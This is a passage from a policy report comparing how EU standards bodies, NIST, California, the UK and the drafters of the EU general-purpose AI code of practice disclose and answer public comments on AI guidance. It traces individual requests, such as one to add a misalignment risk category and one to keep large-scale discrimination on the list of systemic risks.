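As Anjinho noted in April, the Court took no position on whether an overriding public interest might also justify disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The campaigners' argument is therefore a reasonable extension of the case law, and a court could accept or reject it without contradicting either judgment.

### The Commission's objections

The Commission answers that a draft standard has no legal effect. A standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it, so the draft is not law and *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply. This describes a draft's status correctly, but by itself it would justify only a delay, since the standard later becomes part of EU law. The Commission therefore adds that minutes, agendas and experts' contributions should not count as part of EU law either.

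EN 18286 shows why the second claim matters. When the Commission replied in February, it had cited no standard for the AI Act. It has since cited EN 18286, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a digest by the law firm Arthur Cox, so providers that follow the standard are now presumed to comply with the Act's rules on quality management. The Court's reasoning on free access now covers the finished text. The Commission can no longer refuse access to the enquiry comments on the ground that the standard has no legal effect. It would have to argue that the comments remain outside EU law even though the standard they helped to shape is now part of it.

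The Commission also draws too broad a conclusion from *Public.Resource.Org*. It reasons that because the ruling creates no overriding public interest in preparatory documents, the Commission must protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. But an overriding public interest could have another basis, and Anjinho had specifically asked about the standards' effect on fundamental rights.

On fundamental rights, the Commission pointed to other safeguards. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after the Commission cites it. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. These safeguards would work better with an open record, because a government deciding whether to object could see which faults reviewers had already reported and how the committee had answered them.

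The argument about commercial harm is strongest for late drafts, because fewer people would pay for a finished standard if an almost identical text were free. It is weaker for agendas and membership lists, which nobody buys. It is also weaker for comment tables, because a company would struggle to build a compliant system from the parts of a draft they quote.

The Commission made none of these distinctions and gave no figures. It said that disclosing preparatory content would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. But later in the same reply, it wrote that the effect on the organisations' business model of publishing the groups' composition and content "would have to be assessed". Until someone makes that assessment, the Commission can't be sure how much harm disclosure would cause, if any.

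Protecting personal data is a better reason for withholding names, but it doesn't justify withholding everything. CEN and CENELEC could publish a list of the organisations represented without naming individuals. They would first have to collect this information, because the platform does not record it.

### Which documents does the Commission hold?

A request can fail before anyone weighs these arguments, because Regulation 1049/2001 applies to documents that EU institutions hold, and CEN and CENELEC are not EU institutions. The Commission also maintains that it held no documents about JTC 21's membership or ongoing work when the campaigners made their request.

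That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's account of its own involvement. Seven of its officials serve as counsellors to JTC 21, attending meetings and reviewing drafts, and several can open the committee's folders. The Commission might reply that reading a document on someone else's platform does not amount to holding it, and a court could agree. But the Commission obtained documents from the standards organisations when Anjinho asked to inspect them.

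The Commission also reviewed every draft in February 2025, three months before the campaigners' request. That request covered only affiliations, agendas and minutes, so it did not include the review. A request for the officials' comments on the drafts would still face the argument about commercial interests, but the Commission could hardly claim not to have those comments.

### Could the Commission require more openness?

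The Commission calls the procedures of CEN and CENELEC internal matters, but it already attaches conditions to its requests for standards. Its request for the AI standards requires the two organisations to report every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and civil society. A future request could perhaps require them to publish minutes or dispositions. They also receive EU funding, which might carry similar conditions. It is less clear whether current law allows any of this, and Anjinho wanted to discuss that question, among others.

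The campaigners proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model. The Commission rejected this, mainly because the rules on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies. That objection doesn't apply to publishing minutes, which CEN and CENELEC could do regardless of who sat on the committee.

New legislation could settle the question. On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed repealing the 2012 regulation on standardisation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal's publication on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which works on open technology. The Commission wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from around six years to four, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026).

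The measures reported so far, including free access to finished standards, would not make minutes, comment tables or lists of members public. Free access would largely write into law what the Court has already decided. Shorter deadlines could make the lack of these records matter more, because experts would have less time to check an editor's answers before publication. Anjinho's request came seven weeks after the proposal, early enough for the European Parliament and the Council to take it into account.

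The proposal would also allow greater use of alternatives to harmonised standards. The AI Act already lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" in some circumstances. In February the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered unsatisfactory standards. If its officials wrote the specifications, the Commission would hold the drafts and the comments on them, and the public could request both under Regulation 1049/2001. The argument that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's sales would be much weaker.

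## What do government agencies publish when they revise AI guidance?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has posted the comments on its main AI drafts, usually with the names of the people and organisations that sent them. JTC 21 keeps the same information confidential. But NIST rarely explains how it handled each comment, so outsiders can read the requests without learning why it accepted some and rejected others.

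NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, and its AI guidance is voluntary. NIST staff decide what goes into the final text, and nobody outside the agency votes on drafts.

### How NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework

Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in its defence authorisation act for 2021, as an article on Mondaq, a site for law firms' commentary, recounts. The work then went through these stages:

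- July 2021: NIST issued a request for information, which puts open questions to the public before there is a draft. NIST (2021) later extended the deadline to 15 September.
- October 2021: it published a summary of the responses and held a three-day workshop.
- December 2021: it released a concept paper that drew on both.
- March 2022: it released the first full draft, took comments until 29 April and held a second workshop.
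- August 2022: it released a second draft, along with part of a "playbook" of suggested actions.
- January 2023: it published version 1.0.

NIST says it received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. It still directs readers to a page with the comments.

NIST's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* describes the process of developing it as "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative." "Open" is fair, since anyone could comment on two complete drafts without joining an organization. "Consensus-driven" means less here than it does in a standards body, because a commenter who disagreed with NIST could only comment again on the next draft.

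When NIST released the first draft, it also promised that feedback received by the deadline "will be incorporated into a second draft". It can't have meant all of the feedback, because commenters often want opposite things. NIST again referred to feedback it had incorporated when it announced the second draft, and it wrote on its public engagement page that it "has considered all suggestions". Outsiders can't check that claim, just as they can't check CEN's claim to have answered every comment.

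NIST's October 2021 summary groups the answers to the agency's opening questions. NIST wrote it before there was a draft, so it doesn't show how the agency handled comments on the drafts. NIST posted those comments without a table of its decisions.

Some commenters made their requests easy to trace. In its comments on the second draft, Amazon Web Services gave the location of each passage, the wording it wanted and its reasons. The ISO comment table has almost the same information, plus a last column for the committee's answer.

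Without that column, commenters have to work out whether their comments had any effect. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, wrote that it was happy to see some of its earlier feedback in the second draft. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), about a different NIST document on the misuse of powerful models, similarly welcomes "several changes aligned with our earlier feedback". "Aligned" is a careful word, because both groups could see that the text had moved in their direction but not why. Other commenters may have asked for the same changes, or NIST's staff may have planned them already.

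### The comments on the Generative AI Profile

NIST supplements the framework with profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or sector. The first was the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1. An October 2023 executive order gave NIST 270 days to produce it. NIST based the draft on the work of a public working group and responses to another request for information (NIST, 2023), and posted it on 29 April 2024.

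In its formal notice, NIST (2024) asked for comments on this draft and three others by 2 June. People could send them by email or through the government's website for comments on regulations, according to the copy of the notice in the Federal Register (2024), the official gazette.

NIST then posted the comments on the profile in a two-column list of submitters and dates. The 82 entries include comments from OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, research groups such as METR and Apollo Research, the attorney general of Tennessee with 13 other states, and several private individuals, one of them anonymous. Readers can therefore see what OpenAI asked for in its own name.

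NIST's list of submissions has no column for a decision. Three submissions arrived one day after the deadline, and a fourth, from the trade association USTelecom, arrived on 26 June. NIST had warned that it might not consider late submissions. It posted these four anyway, but the list doesn't show whether it considered them.

The final profile came out on 26 July, 54 days after comments closed. The draft listed more than 400 actions for managing risks, according to Digital Policy Alert. The final version has a little over 200, according to *NIST: Generative AI Profile*, a web page by one of the organisations that gave input. NIST must have cut or merged about half of the actions in that time. Readers could compare the two lists to identify every missing action, but they would not find an explanation for each.

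The final text does name the staff and guest researchers who contributed to it. Which of them decided on which comments is not public.

### Tracing one request: a category for misalignment

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of highly capable AI, sent one of the 82 comments. In *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), MIRI asks NIST to add a category for misalignment risks to the profile's list. It defines these as risks that arise when an AI system's objectives, actions or behaviour don't match human values, intentions or expectations.

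The April draft has no such category. It mentions misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems only within a broader category, "Human-AI Configuration", which also covers problems such as people trusting a system too much.

The July text has no such category either. Its twelve risks range from chemical and biological weapons to intellectual property. The definition of "Human-AI Configuration" is also narrower. It now covers how people misjudge AI systems or become attached to them, and no longer mentions misaligned goals or deceptive behaviour, although MIRI had asked for the subject to be more prominent.

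Anyone can confirm this by comparing the two texts, but why it happened is harder to establish. The final profile contains one likely explanation. It states that NIST focused on risks that already had empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. NIST's staff may have counted misalignment among the speculative risks, but the profile doesn't explicitly apply this rule to misalignment or to MIRI's request.

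Other explanations fit the published record just as well:

- Another commenter may have asked NIST to remove the references, perhaps because they sat oddly in a category about people's behaviour.
- NIST may have removed them while shortening the document, without intending any judgement on misalignment.
- The staff may have agreed with MIRI in principle but lacked the time to write a new category before the deadline in the executive order.

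Reading the other 81 entries would help with the first of these. If a company had asked for exactly this deletion, that might explain the cut, but it wouldn't prove it, since NIST might have had its own reasons. If nobody had asked for it in the entries, the idea probably came from inside the agency or from a conversation that left no public record. NIST says it took informal input as well as formal comments when it developed the main framework.

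NIST could have settled most of this with a one-line explanation. MIRI could have answered "not accepted: insufficient evidence in current systems" with evidence at the next revision, or answered "not accepted: covered elsewhere" by pointing out that the topic was no longer covered elsewhere.

NIST has written such lines for some of its cryptographic standards. Its AI Safety Institute also announced the main changes it made in the second draft of its misuse guidance after receiving comments, including new advice for companies along the AI supply chain. Like most changelogs, that list leaves out rejected requests, such as MIRI's.

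### NIST's drafts in 2026

NIST has kept up a steady flow of drafts since then.

| Draft | Subject | Comment period |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile, preliminary draft (IR 8596) | Cybersecurity for organisations that adopt AI | 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026 |
| Zero draft on AI documentation | What to publish about models and datasets | July to 16 September 2026 |
| TEVV-Athlon framework (AI 200-2) | How to design tests of an AI system | 7 August to 6 October 2026 |
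| Adversarial machine learning (SP 2400-102e2026) | Attacks on AI systems, and defences | 9 November to 18 December 2026 |
| Evaluating SI-driven uplift (SP 2400-801) | How to measure what AI adds to people's abilities | 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |

The Cyber AI Profile goes through an extra round of drafting. Farmer (2026), in *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, says that NIST would review comments on the preliminary draft before releasing an "initial public draft". Two industry groups have published their requests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that they want NIST to distinguish more clearly between kinds of AI risk and to cover the difficulty of telling human users from AI ones. Anyone can check whether the next draft makes these changes.

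NIST's commitments to make comments public vary by draft. Submissions on the zero draft "will become part of the public record". NIST's framework for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), states only that the agency "may release comments" and that the Freedom of Information Act covers them, so someone who wants to read them may have to file a request. The reason for the difference isn't obvious, since both drafts are voluntary guidance from NIST, which took comments on both in the same summer.

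The TEVV-Athlon notice also says that staff may use AI to summarise or analyse the comments. This could help a small team get through many submissions, but it could also cause a point to be missed if the software leaves it out of the summary and nobody checks the original. Publishing a decision on each comment would expose such mistakes, because commenters would notice that theirs was missing.

When comments are public, other people can at least organise them. NIST received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026 after it asked for information on the security of AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, presents recommendations from those comments. It gives readers what an agency's own summary might, except that only NIST can say which recommendations it intends to follow.

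### Zero drafts

NIST has also started writing drafts for standards bodies. It calls them "zero drafts" because they come before a committee's own first draft. NIST says it began the project because formal standards take too long and many people with the needed expertise don't normally take part in standards work.

For each topic, NIST releases a concept paper for comment. It then writes a draft, revises it after further rounds of comments and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The pilot covers two topics, testing and the documentation that developers publish about their models and datasets. NIST chose both from a longer list after asking for suggestions, and adjusted them to avoid overlap with existing projects.

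The documentation draft came out in July 2026, about 16 months after NIST first posted its page on the project. That isn't especially quick, though a thorough draft may save the committee that receives it some of that time later. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST may still use late comments in its own contributions to the standards body's work.

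Zero drafts let outsiders comment while the first text is still being written. A hospital, for example, can email its comments without going through a national standards body. But NIST keeps the final say. It describes the drafts as "stakeholder-driven" but adds that "they ultimately will be NIST proposals".

The open process also ends when NIST hands the text to a standards body, and NIST expects the text to change during formal standardisation. Suppose the hospital persuades NIST to write "shall" in a clause on independent testing, and the standards committee changes it to "should" two years later. The hospital's comment to NIST would be on the public record, but the comment that led to the change would be confidential if the standards body follows rules like those of CEN and CENELEC.

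### A revision of the framework, and a new name

NIST always expected to revise the framework itself, and its engagement page mentions an "eventual revision" once people have several years of experience with version 1.0. By June 2026, the framework's main page had a one-line notice that the revision was under way. The notice gives no reason or timetable.

NIST may also revise the framework for reasons other than experience. In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. If NIST removes them, the reason will be public, even though it won't have come from the comments. Commenters who want to keep the references will be addressing staff who have instructions to remove them. A table of dispositions would be misleading if it presented that decision as a response to technical arguments.

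A second instruction, an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in every new document. The order doesn't require them to alter historical documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. By the next day, NIST had retitled its 2017 page *Super intelligence*, but the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

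The change from "AI" to "SI" makes versions harder to compare. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft update to its report on adversarial machine learning. The last edition, from March 2025, was numbered NIST AI 100-2, while the draft is numbered SP 2400-102e2026 and refers to "SI systems" throughout. A redline between the two would mark every switch from "AI" to "SI" along with the substantive changes. Someone who searches for comments on "AI" guidance may also miss the newest drafts, such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

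### Why binding rules get answers

American agencies answer comments when they make binding rules, because they can lose in court if they don't. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and issue the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts can strike down an arbitrary rule, and they have long treated silence on an important objection as a sign that the agency didn't think the matter through. The Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments".

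Roughly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that could require changing the rule. The agency may group similar comments and answer them together. It may also reject all of them, as long as it gives adequate reasons.

For example, in 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed that developers of certified health-record software publish information about the predictive tools that their software "enables or interfaces with". Commenters objected that developers couldn't obtain this information for other companies' tools. The final rule, published in January 2024, covers only tools that the developer supplies. Its preamble summarises the objections and explains the change. Outsiders can therefore follow the request, the decision and the reason in one public document, which they can't do for MIRI's comment.

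An agency that doesn't adequately answer an important comment risks having a court block its rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend an Environmental Protection Agency plan to cut air pollution that drifts across state borders. The agency had calculated the plan's requirements for 23 states together, and commenters raised the possibility that some states would drop out. The majority concluded that the agency had probably failed to explain why the same requirements would still make sense with fewer states. The dissenting judges thought that nobody had raised this objection clearly enough. Because judges can disagree about which comments need an answer, agencies tend to answer more than they have to.

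None of this applies to the AI Risk Management Framework. The Act exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy from notice and comment, and a voluntary framework imposes no obligation that a company could challenge in court. NIST invites comments because it finds them useful or because the government has told it to consult.

NIST has no duty to explain a change in its guidance to anyone who objected to it. That is easy to defend while the guidance is voluntary in practice, but harder when other laws refer to it. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives some protection to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. The law names the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile as one such framework, so if NIST drops an action from the profile, it may change what a company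 needs to do to qualify.

### California's summary of feedback

Agencies and expert groups can also explain their revisions voluntarily. After vetoing an AI safety bill in September 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics to advise on regulating the most advanced models. They published a draft of their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, took comments for three weeks and issued the final version in June.

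More than 60 submissions came in. The final Californian report summarises them without attributing any point to a particular commenter, and explains how the authors changed the text. By contrast, NIST published who asked for what in the Generative AI Profile, but not what it did about those requests.

The Californian approach is more useful for most readers, who are more likely to read a few pages on what critics said and what the authors did about it than to open 82 separate comments. The report also names its authors, so readers know who made the choices.

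The weakness is that readers have to trust the summary. If it reported that some commenters considered independent testing too expensive, readers couldn't tell whether the objection came from hospitals with small budgets or from the largest AI developers, which would affect how much weight to give it. If the summary left out a point, only the commenter who made it would notice. The report was advice to the state, not law, though legislators drew on it for the state's 2025 law on safety frameworks.

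### The UK's AI cyber security code

The British government explained its decisions more fully. In May 2024 it published a draft code of practice on the cyber security of AI, asked for views, and said it wanted to turn the code into an international standard.

The consultation received 123 responses. In January 2025 the government published a reply together with the final code. For each consultation question, the reply gives the share of respondents in favour, the main criticisms and the government's answer. About 80% of respondents supported the overall plan. The final code has thirteen principles, one more than the draft. The added principle covers the safe disposal of data and models when an organisation retires a system.

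Percentages can mislead because they count a trade association with hundreds of members the same as one consultant, and people who dislike an idea may not bother to respond. The government's answers to criticisms are more informative because they give reasons that people can dispute. However, they mostly deal with themes, so a respondent with an unusual request might not find it mentioned.

The code was easy to hand over to ETSI because, although voluntary, it already used "shall" and "should" as a standards committee would. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223, in spring 2025. It then developed the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026 after the national standards organisations had approved it.

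ETSI publishes its finished standards for free, so anyone can compare the government's draft, the final code, the specification and the European standard. The published explanation covers only the changes from the draft to the final code. If ETSI changed a "shall" in the government's code to a "should", a reader could find the change within minutes, but the discussion behind it would have taken place among ETSI's members.

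## How was the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI revised?

The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI published three complete drafts in four months, with notes explaining many of their changes. But the comments they received were confidential. Outsiders can follow the code's drafting more closely than that of a European standard, but unlike with NIST's main drafts, they can't look up who asked for what.

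The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission says it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and that this should reduce their paperwork. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies that breach the duties in the Act that underlie the code.

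### From consultation to final text

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, ran a seven-week consultation in the summer of 2024. It also appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the code. People who wanted to take part in the drafting rounds had to sign up by 25 August. The European Commission (2024) reported that nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September.

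Participants joined one or more of four working groups. The first covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. In each round the chairs published a draft, participants commented in writing and at online meetings, and the chairs wrote the next version.

| Round | Written comments | Submissions | Next text |
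|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Seven weeks to 18 September 2024 | 427 | First draft, 14 November 2024 |
| First draft | 14 to 28 November 2024 | 354 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 to 15 January 2025 | 336 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 to 30 March 2025 | No separate figure | Final code, 10 July 2025 |

The chairs had only three weeks to read 354 submissions and write the second draft. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) warned readers not to assume that an unchanged passage was settled, because "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet".

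The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, which the chairs missed by more than two months. The MediaLaws article *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* attributes the delay to criticism of the third draft. It says that drafting paused and that providers were consulted before the final version came out.

On the day of publication, the AI Office thanked participants in a message that CEPIC, a picture-industry association, reposted in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The message listed more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 working group meetings and plenaries, and more than 1,600 feedback responses. The Commission's questions and answers give the same figures for stakeholders and feedback responses, and add that the chairs drew on 40 workshops. The Commission's press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), mentions only "over 1,000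 stakeholders".

These totals are hard to reconcile with the figures for each round. The first three rounds produced 1,117 submissions. If the total of 1,600 includes the consultation, the third draft received about 480 responses. If it covers only comments on the drafts, the third draft received more than 900. The last round was therefore the busiest or close to it, but the published totals don't show exactly how many responses it received.

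The code also became shorter, going from 22 measures in the first draft to 21 commitments in the second, 18 in the third and 12 in the final version. Some of the missing ones are now part of others, so readers have to search by subject to find out what happened to a particular duty.

### What participants and the public could see

The feedback form for the first draft (European AI Office, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024) asked participants to rate each measure by choosing one of four answers, from removing it entirely to leaving it more or less as it was. Participants could then explain their rating and suggest improvements. Each organisation could submit only one form, so its representatives had to agree on their answers.

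Participants could write up to 2,000 characters in each box on transparency and copyright, but only 500, or about 80 words, in each box on the list of systemic risks. In that space, a participant could ask for a risk to be removed from the list but could hardly argue about its legal basis. Participants could upload longer papers at the end.

The AI Office promised to keep the responses confidential. The table compares what the public and participants could see.

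| Part of the record | The public | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | All three, in full | The same |
| Comments | Only those that their authors chose to publish | Their own, plus what they heard at meetings |
| Dispositions | No list of decisions on individual comments | The same |
| Reasons | The chairs' notes in the second and third drafts | The same, plus answers at meetings |
| Decision-makers | The names of all 13 chairs and vice-chairs | The same |
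| Notes of the provider workshops | Not promised to the public | Minutes, which the Commission promised to share |

The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) promised the minutes to everyone in the plenary, "to maintain transparency". That would have let about 1,000 people, including many critics of the providers, check what those companies had told the chairs. The chairs also gave the plenary a summary of the working group discussions.

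Some organisations published their own comments. COMMUNIA (2024), an association that campaigns for the public domain, posted its response to the consultation. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, published its comments on the first draft's systemic risks in *EU AI Act* (2024). Readers can trace individual requests this way but can't treat the published comments as a fair sample, because a company that wants a weaker code has little reason to say so publicly.

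The AI Office could release more without breaking its promise. For example, it could publish the ratings, which would show how many participants wanted to remove each measure. Totals by type of organisation would be even more informative, but the AI Office would have to combine small groups so that readers couldn't identify anyone.

### Changes that the chairs explained

In the first draft, the chairs listed open questions for reviewers. From the second draft on, they also added notes explaining what they had changed.

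Some of these notes are as informative as a good entry in a comment table. The first draft required a company's safety report to the AI Office to match the one it used for its own decisions. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and that legal departments might demand strict approval before staff could research a risk. The chairs dropped the requirement and instead asked companies to include the reasoning behind their decisions.

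The third draft, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), has more notes of this kind:

- Companies would keep records of serious incidents for 36 months instead of 12, because commenters thought 12 too short.
- Companies would have until November 2025 to find a suitable outside assessor, because commenters doubted that enough assessors existed.
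- Companies could turn down an assessor who refused to respect their trade secrets.
- Many respondents wanted to know how to estimate the computing power used to train a model. The chairs left this out so that the AI Office could cover it in guidance.

The last note is valuable because it explains a request the chairs did not grant. Most of the other notes, like most changelogs, cover only what changed.

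The notes also rarely identify who asked for something, usually referring to "stakeholders" or "some respondents". A note on protecting whistleblowers is more specific and mentions small firms and civil society organisations. Readers can guess that AI companies raised the point about trade secrets, but not how many did.

According to another note, companies would no longer always have to publish their safety frameworks and reports on their models, but only when publication was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The chairs made this change "to better align with the AI Act". The note gives this legal reason but does not describe what commenters had said about publication.

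### Tracing one risk: large-scale discrimination

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Discrimination clearly affects fundamental rights, but people disagree about whether it is specific to the most advanced models. The chairs changed their position on this during the drafting.

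| Version | Number of risks on the main list | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | On the main list, as "large-scale discrimination" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Still on the main list, with examples and two exclusions |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Only an example in a second list, of risks for "potential consideration" |
| Final code, July 2025 | Four | Not on the main list, but companies consider fundamental rights when they identify risks |

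In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) defined one of the listed risks as "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". They asked reviewers which risks to add to the list, but not which to remove.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wanted a broader definition and argued in its comments on the first draft that the words "large-scale" were unnecessary (CDT, 2024). The second draft kept those words, added examples such as the widespread use of a model in automated decisions that matter greatly to people, and excluded lawful free expression and intentional misuse.

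In their note on this part of the second draft, the chairs explained that they had added the criteria they used to choose the risks, but they didn't mention the definition or the exclusions. CDT could see that its request had failed so far, but given the chairs' warning about unchanged passages, it couldn't tell whether they had rejected it.

The third draft dropped discrimination from the main list, and this time the chairs gave two reasons. They had narrowed the list to risks specific to the models' most advanced capabilities, and they thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had previously considered. They named the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

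The chairs do not name discrimination in the note, but readers can infer that they meant it because it was the only risk removed from the second draft's main list. The chairs do explain that they changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because commenters found the earlier label clearer. They do not say whether anyone had asked them to remove a risk.

The first reason also doesn't fully explain the change. The second draft's criteria already included whether a risk was specific to advanced capabilities, yet discrimination was on the list then. The chairs applied the test differently in March than in December, possibly because of the written comments, the provider workshops, meetings with member states, legal advice from the AI Office or more time to think. The wording of the legal definition may also have mattered, since it refers to capabilities, while the second draft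 described discrimination as the result of a model's "propensities", or tendencies. But the chairs didn't give this as their reason.

Still, critics could respond to the reasons that the chairs did publish. A week later, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) went through the other laws and described the gaps in each:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A product built on a powerful model may also fall outside the high-risk rules.
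- The risk assessments in the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated large companies and requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights.
- Regulators were still working out how data protection law applies to AI models.

These points considerably weaken the claim that other laws deal better with the risk, but they don't settle whether discrimination meets the legal definition. On that question, CDT cited research in which larger language models showed more prejudice against speakers of African American English, even though they processed the dialect better. This suggests at least one kind of discrimination can grow as models become more capable. The chairs could have replied that smaller models discriminate too, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones.

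A company's obligations for a risk depended on which list the risk was on. Under the third draft, companies had to define an unacceptable level for each risk on the main list, but could first decide whether a risk on the second, optional list was relevant. CDT pointed out that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had identified, and would not have to check whether it had overlooked any. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) said that providers could refuse to share information about optional risks with European firms that build products on their models.

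The final code partly reversed this change. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, explains that companies list possible systemic risks from several broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. But the law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists only four risks that the final code names, and discrimination is not among them. The firm says the drafters "seesawed" on the definition.

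Suppose many employers use the same model to screen job applicants, and it routinely marks down people from one ethnic group. The second draft would have required the company that made the model to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. Under the final code, the company must consider fundamental rights when it looks for risks, but it has more discretion to conclude that this risk isn't systemic.

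Fundamental rights were partly restored after the civil society groups complained, so their criticism may have had some effect. But the chairs also met members of the European Parliament and national governments during the drafting, and may have heard the same point from them. The final text, *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), begins with the aim of ensuring, among other things, a high level of protection for fundamental rights. That wording was already in the preamble to the first draft, so it doesn't show whose comments succeeded.

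The last round of changes was in some respects the largest, cutting the number of commitments by a third. Law firms prepared comparisons for their clients. Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, lists the main differences between the third draft and the final version, including the replacement of "best efforts" promises in the copyright chapter with firmer commitments. These comparisons help companies comply, but only the chairs and the people they consulted know the reasons for each change.

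### Did the providers have privileged access?

Model providers took part in the plenary alongside the other participants and also attended separate workshops with the chairs. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft was published. A fourth set was held in the week of 24 March 2025.

MediaLaws criticises the limits on participation in the working groups. Each group had about 300 members, but only ten preselected people could speak at a meeting. The others could answer polls, submit questions and fill in the feedback form. The article also argues that the short deadlines favoured large organisations, which could assign several people to the work, over anyone who had to fit it around another job. For example, the comment period on the second draft ran over Christmas and New Year.

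The European Commission answered in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the companies were the code's "main addressees". The AI Act gives this some support. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite all providers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and other interested parties "may support the process". It also requires the AI Office to aim for a code that takes due account of everyone's needs and interests, including those of the people affected. The article therefore permits a special role for providers but does not specify how large that role should be.

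There is also a practical case for the workshops. The chairs expected only a small number of companies to have models with systemic risk, so those companies were a tiny minority in a plenary of nearly 1,000 people. They would have to carry out the code's safety measures, and few others knew details such as how long a test takes or which records the companies already keep. They could also refuse to sign the code if they considered it unworkable.

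But being outnumbered in the plenaries was not much of a disadvantage, because nobody voted in them. The chairs alone wrote the text, so explaining a problem to them in a small meeting was probably more useful than having extra seats at a large one. Civil society groups had reason to want small meetings with the chairs too.

The chairs seem to have accepted this to some extent. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) said they planned to invite civil society organisations and downstream firms, which build products on other companies' models, to additional workshops. MediaLaws says such groups were never invited. The Commission's final total of 40 workshops doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it isn't broken down by type of participant. The offer came in the last round, after providers had attended three sets of workshops.

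The chairs' notes show that the revisions loosened the code in some ways and tightened it in others. The protection for trade secrets made the code easier for providers, as did dropping the rule that companies' internal and external reports must match. Tripling the time that companies must keep incident records made it stricter. Without the confidential comments, outsiders can't compare what each group asked for with what it got.

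The Commission assessed the finished code on 1 August 2025 and concluded that it was adequate and took due account of the interests of those affected. MediaLaws objects that the assessment largely avoided the complaints about procedure. The Commission based its conclusion mainly on the code's content, such as duties that vary with a company's size. The code's content doesn't answer the complaint about access, because a text can be fair to people who had little say in it.

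### How the code will be updated

The AI Office will review the code at least every two years. If that period began when the code came out, the first review is due by July 2027. The AI Office can also start an update earlier in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the AI Act, and it may propose a simpler procedure.

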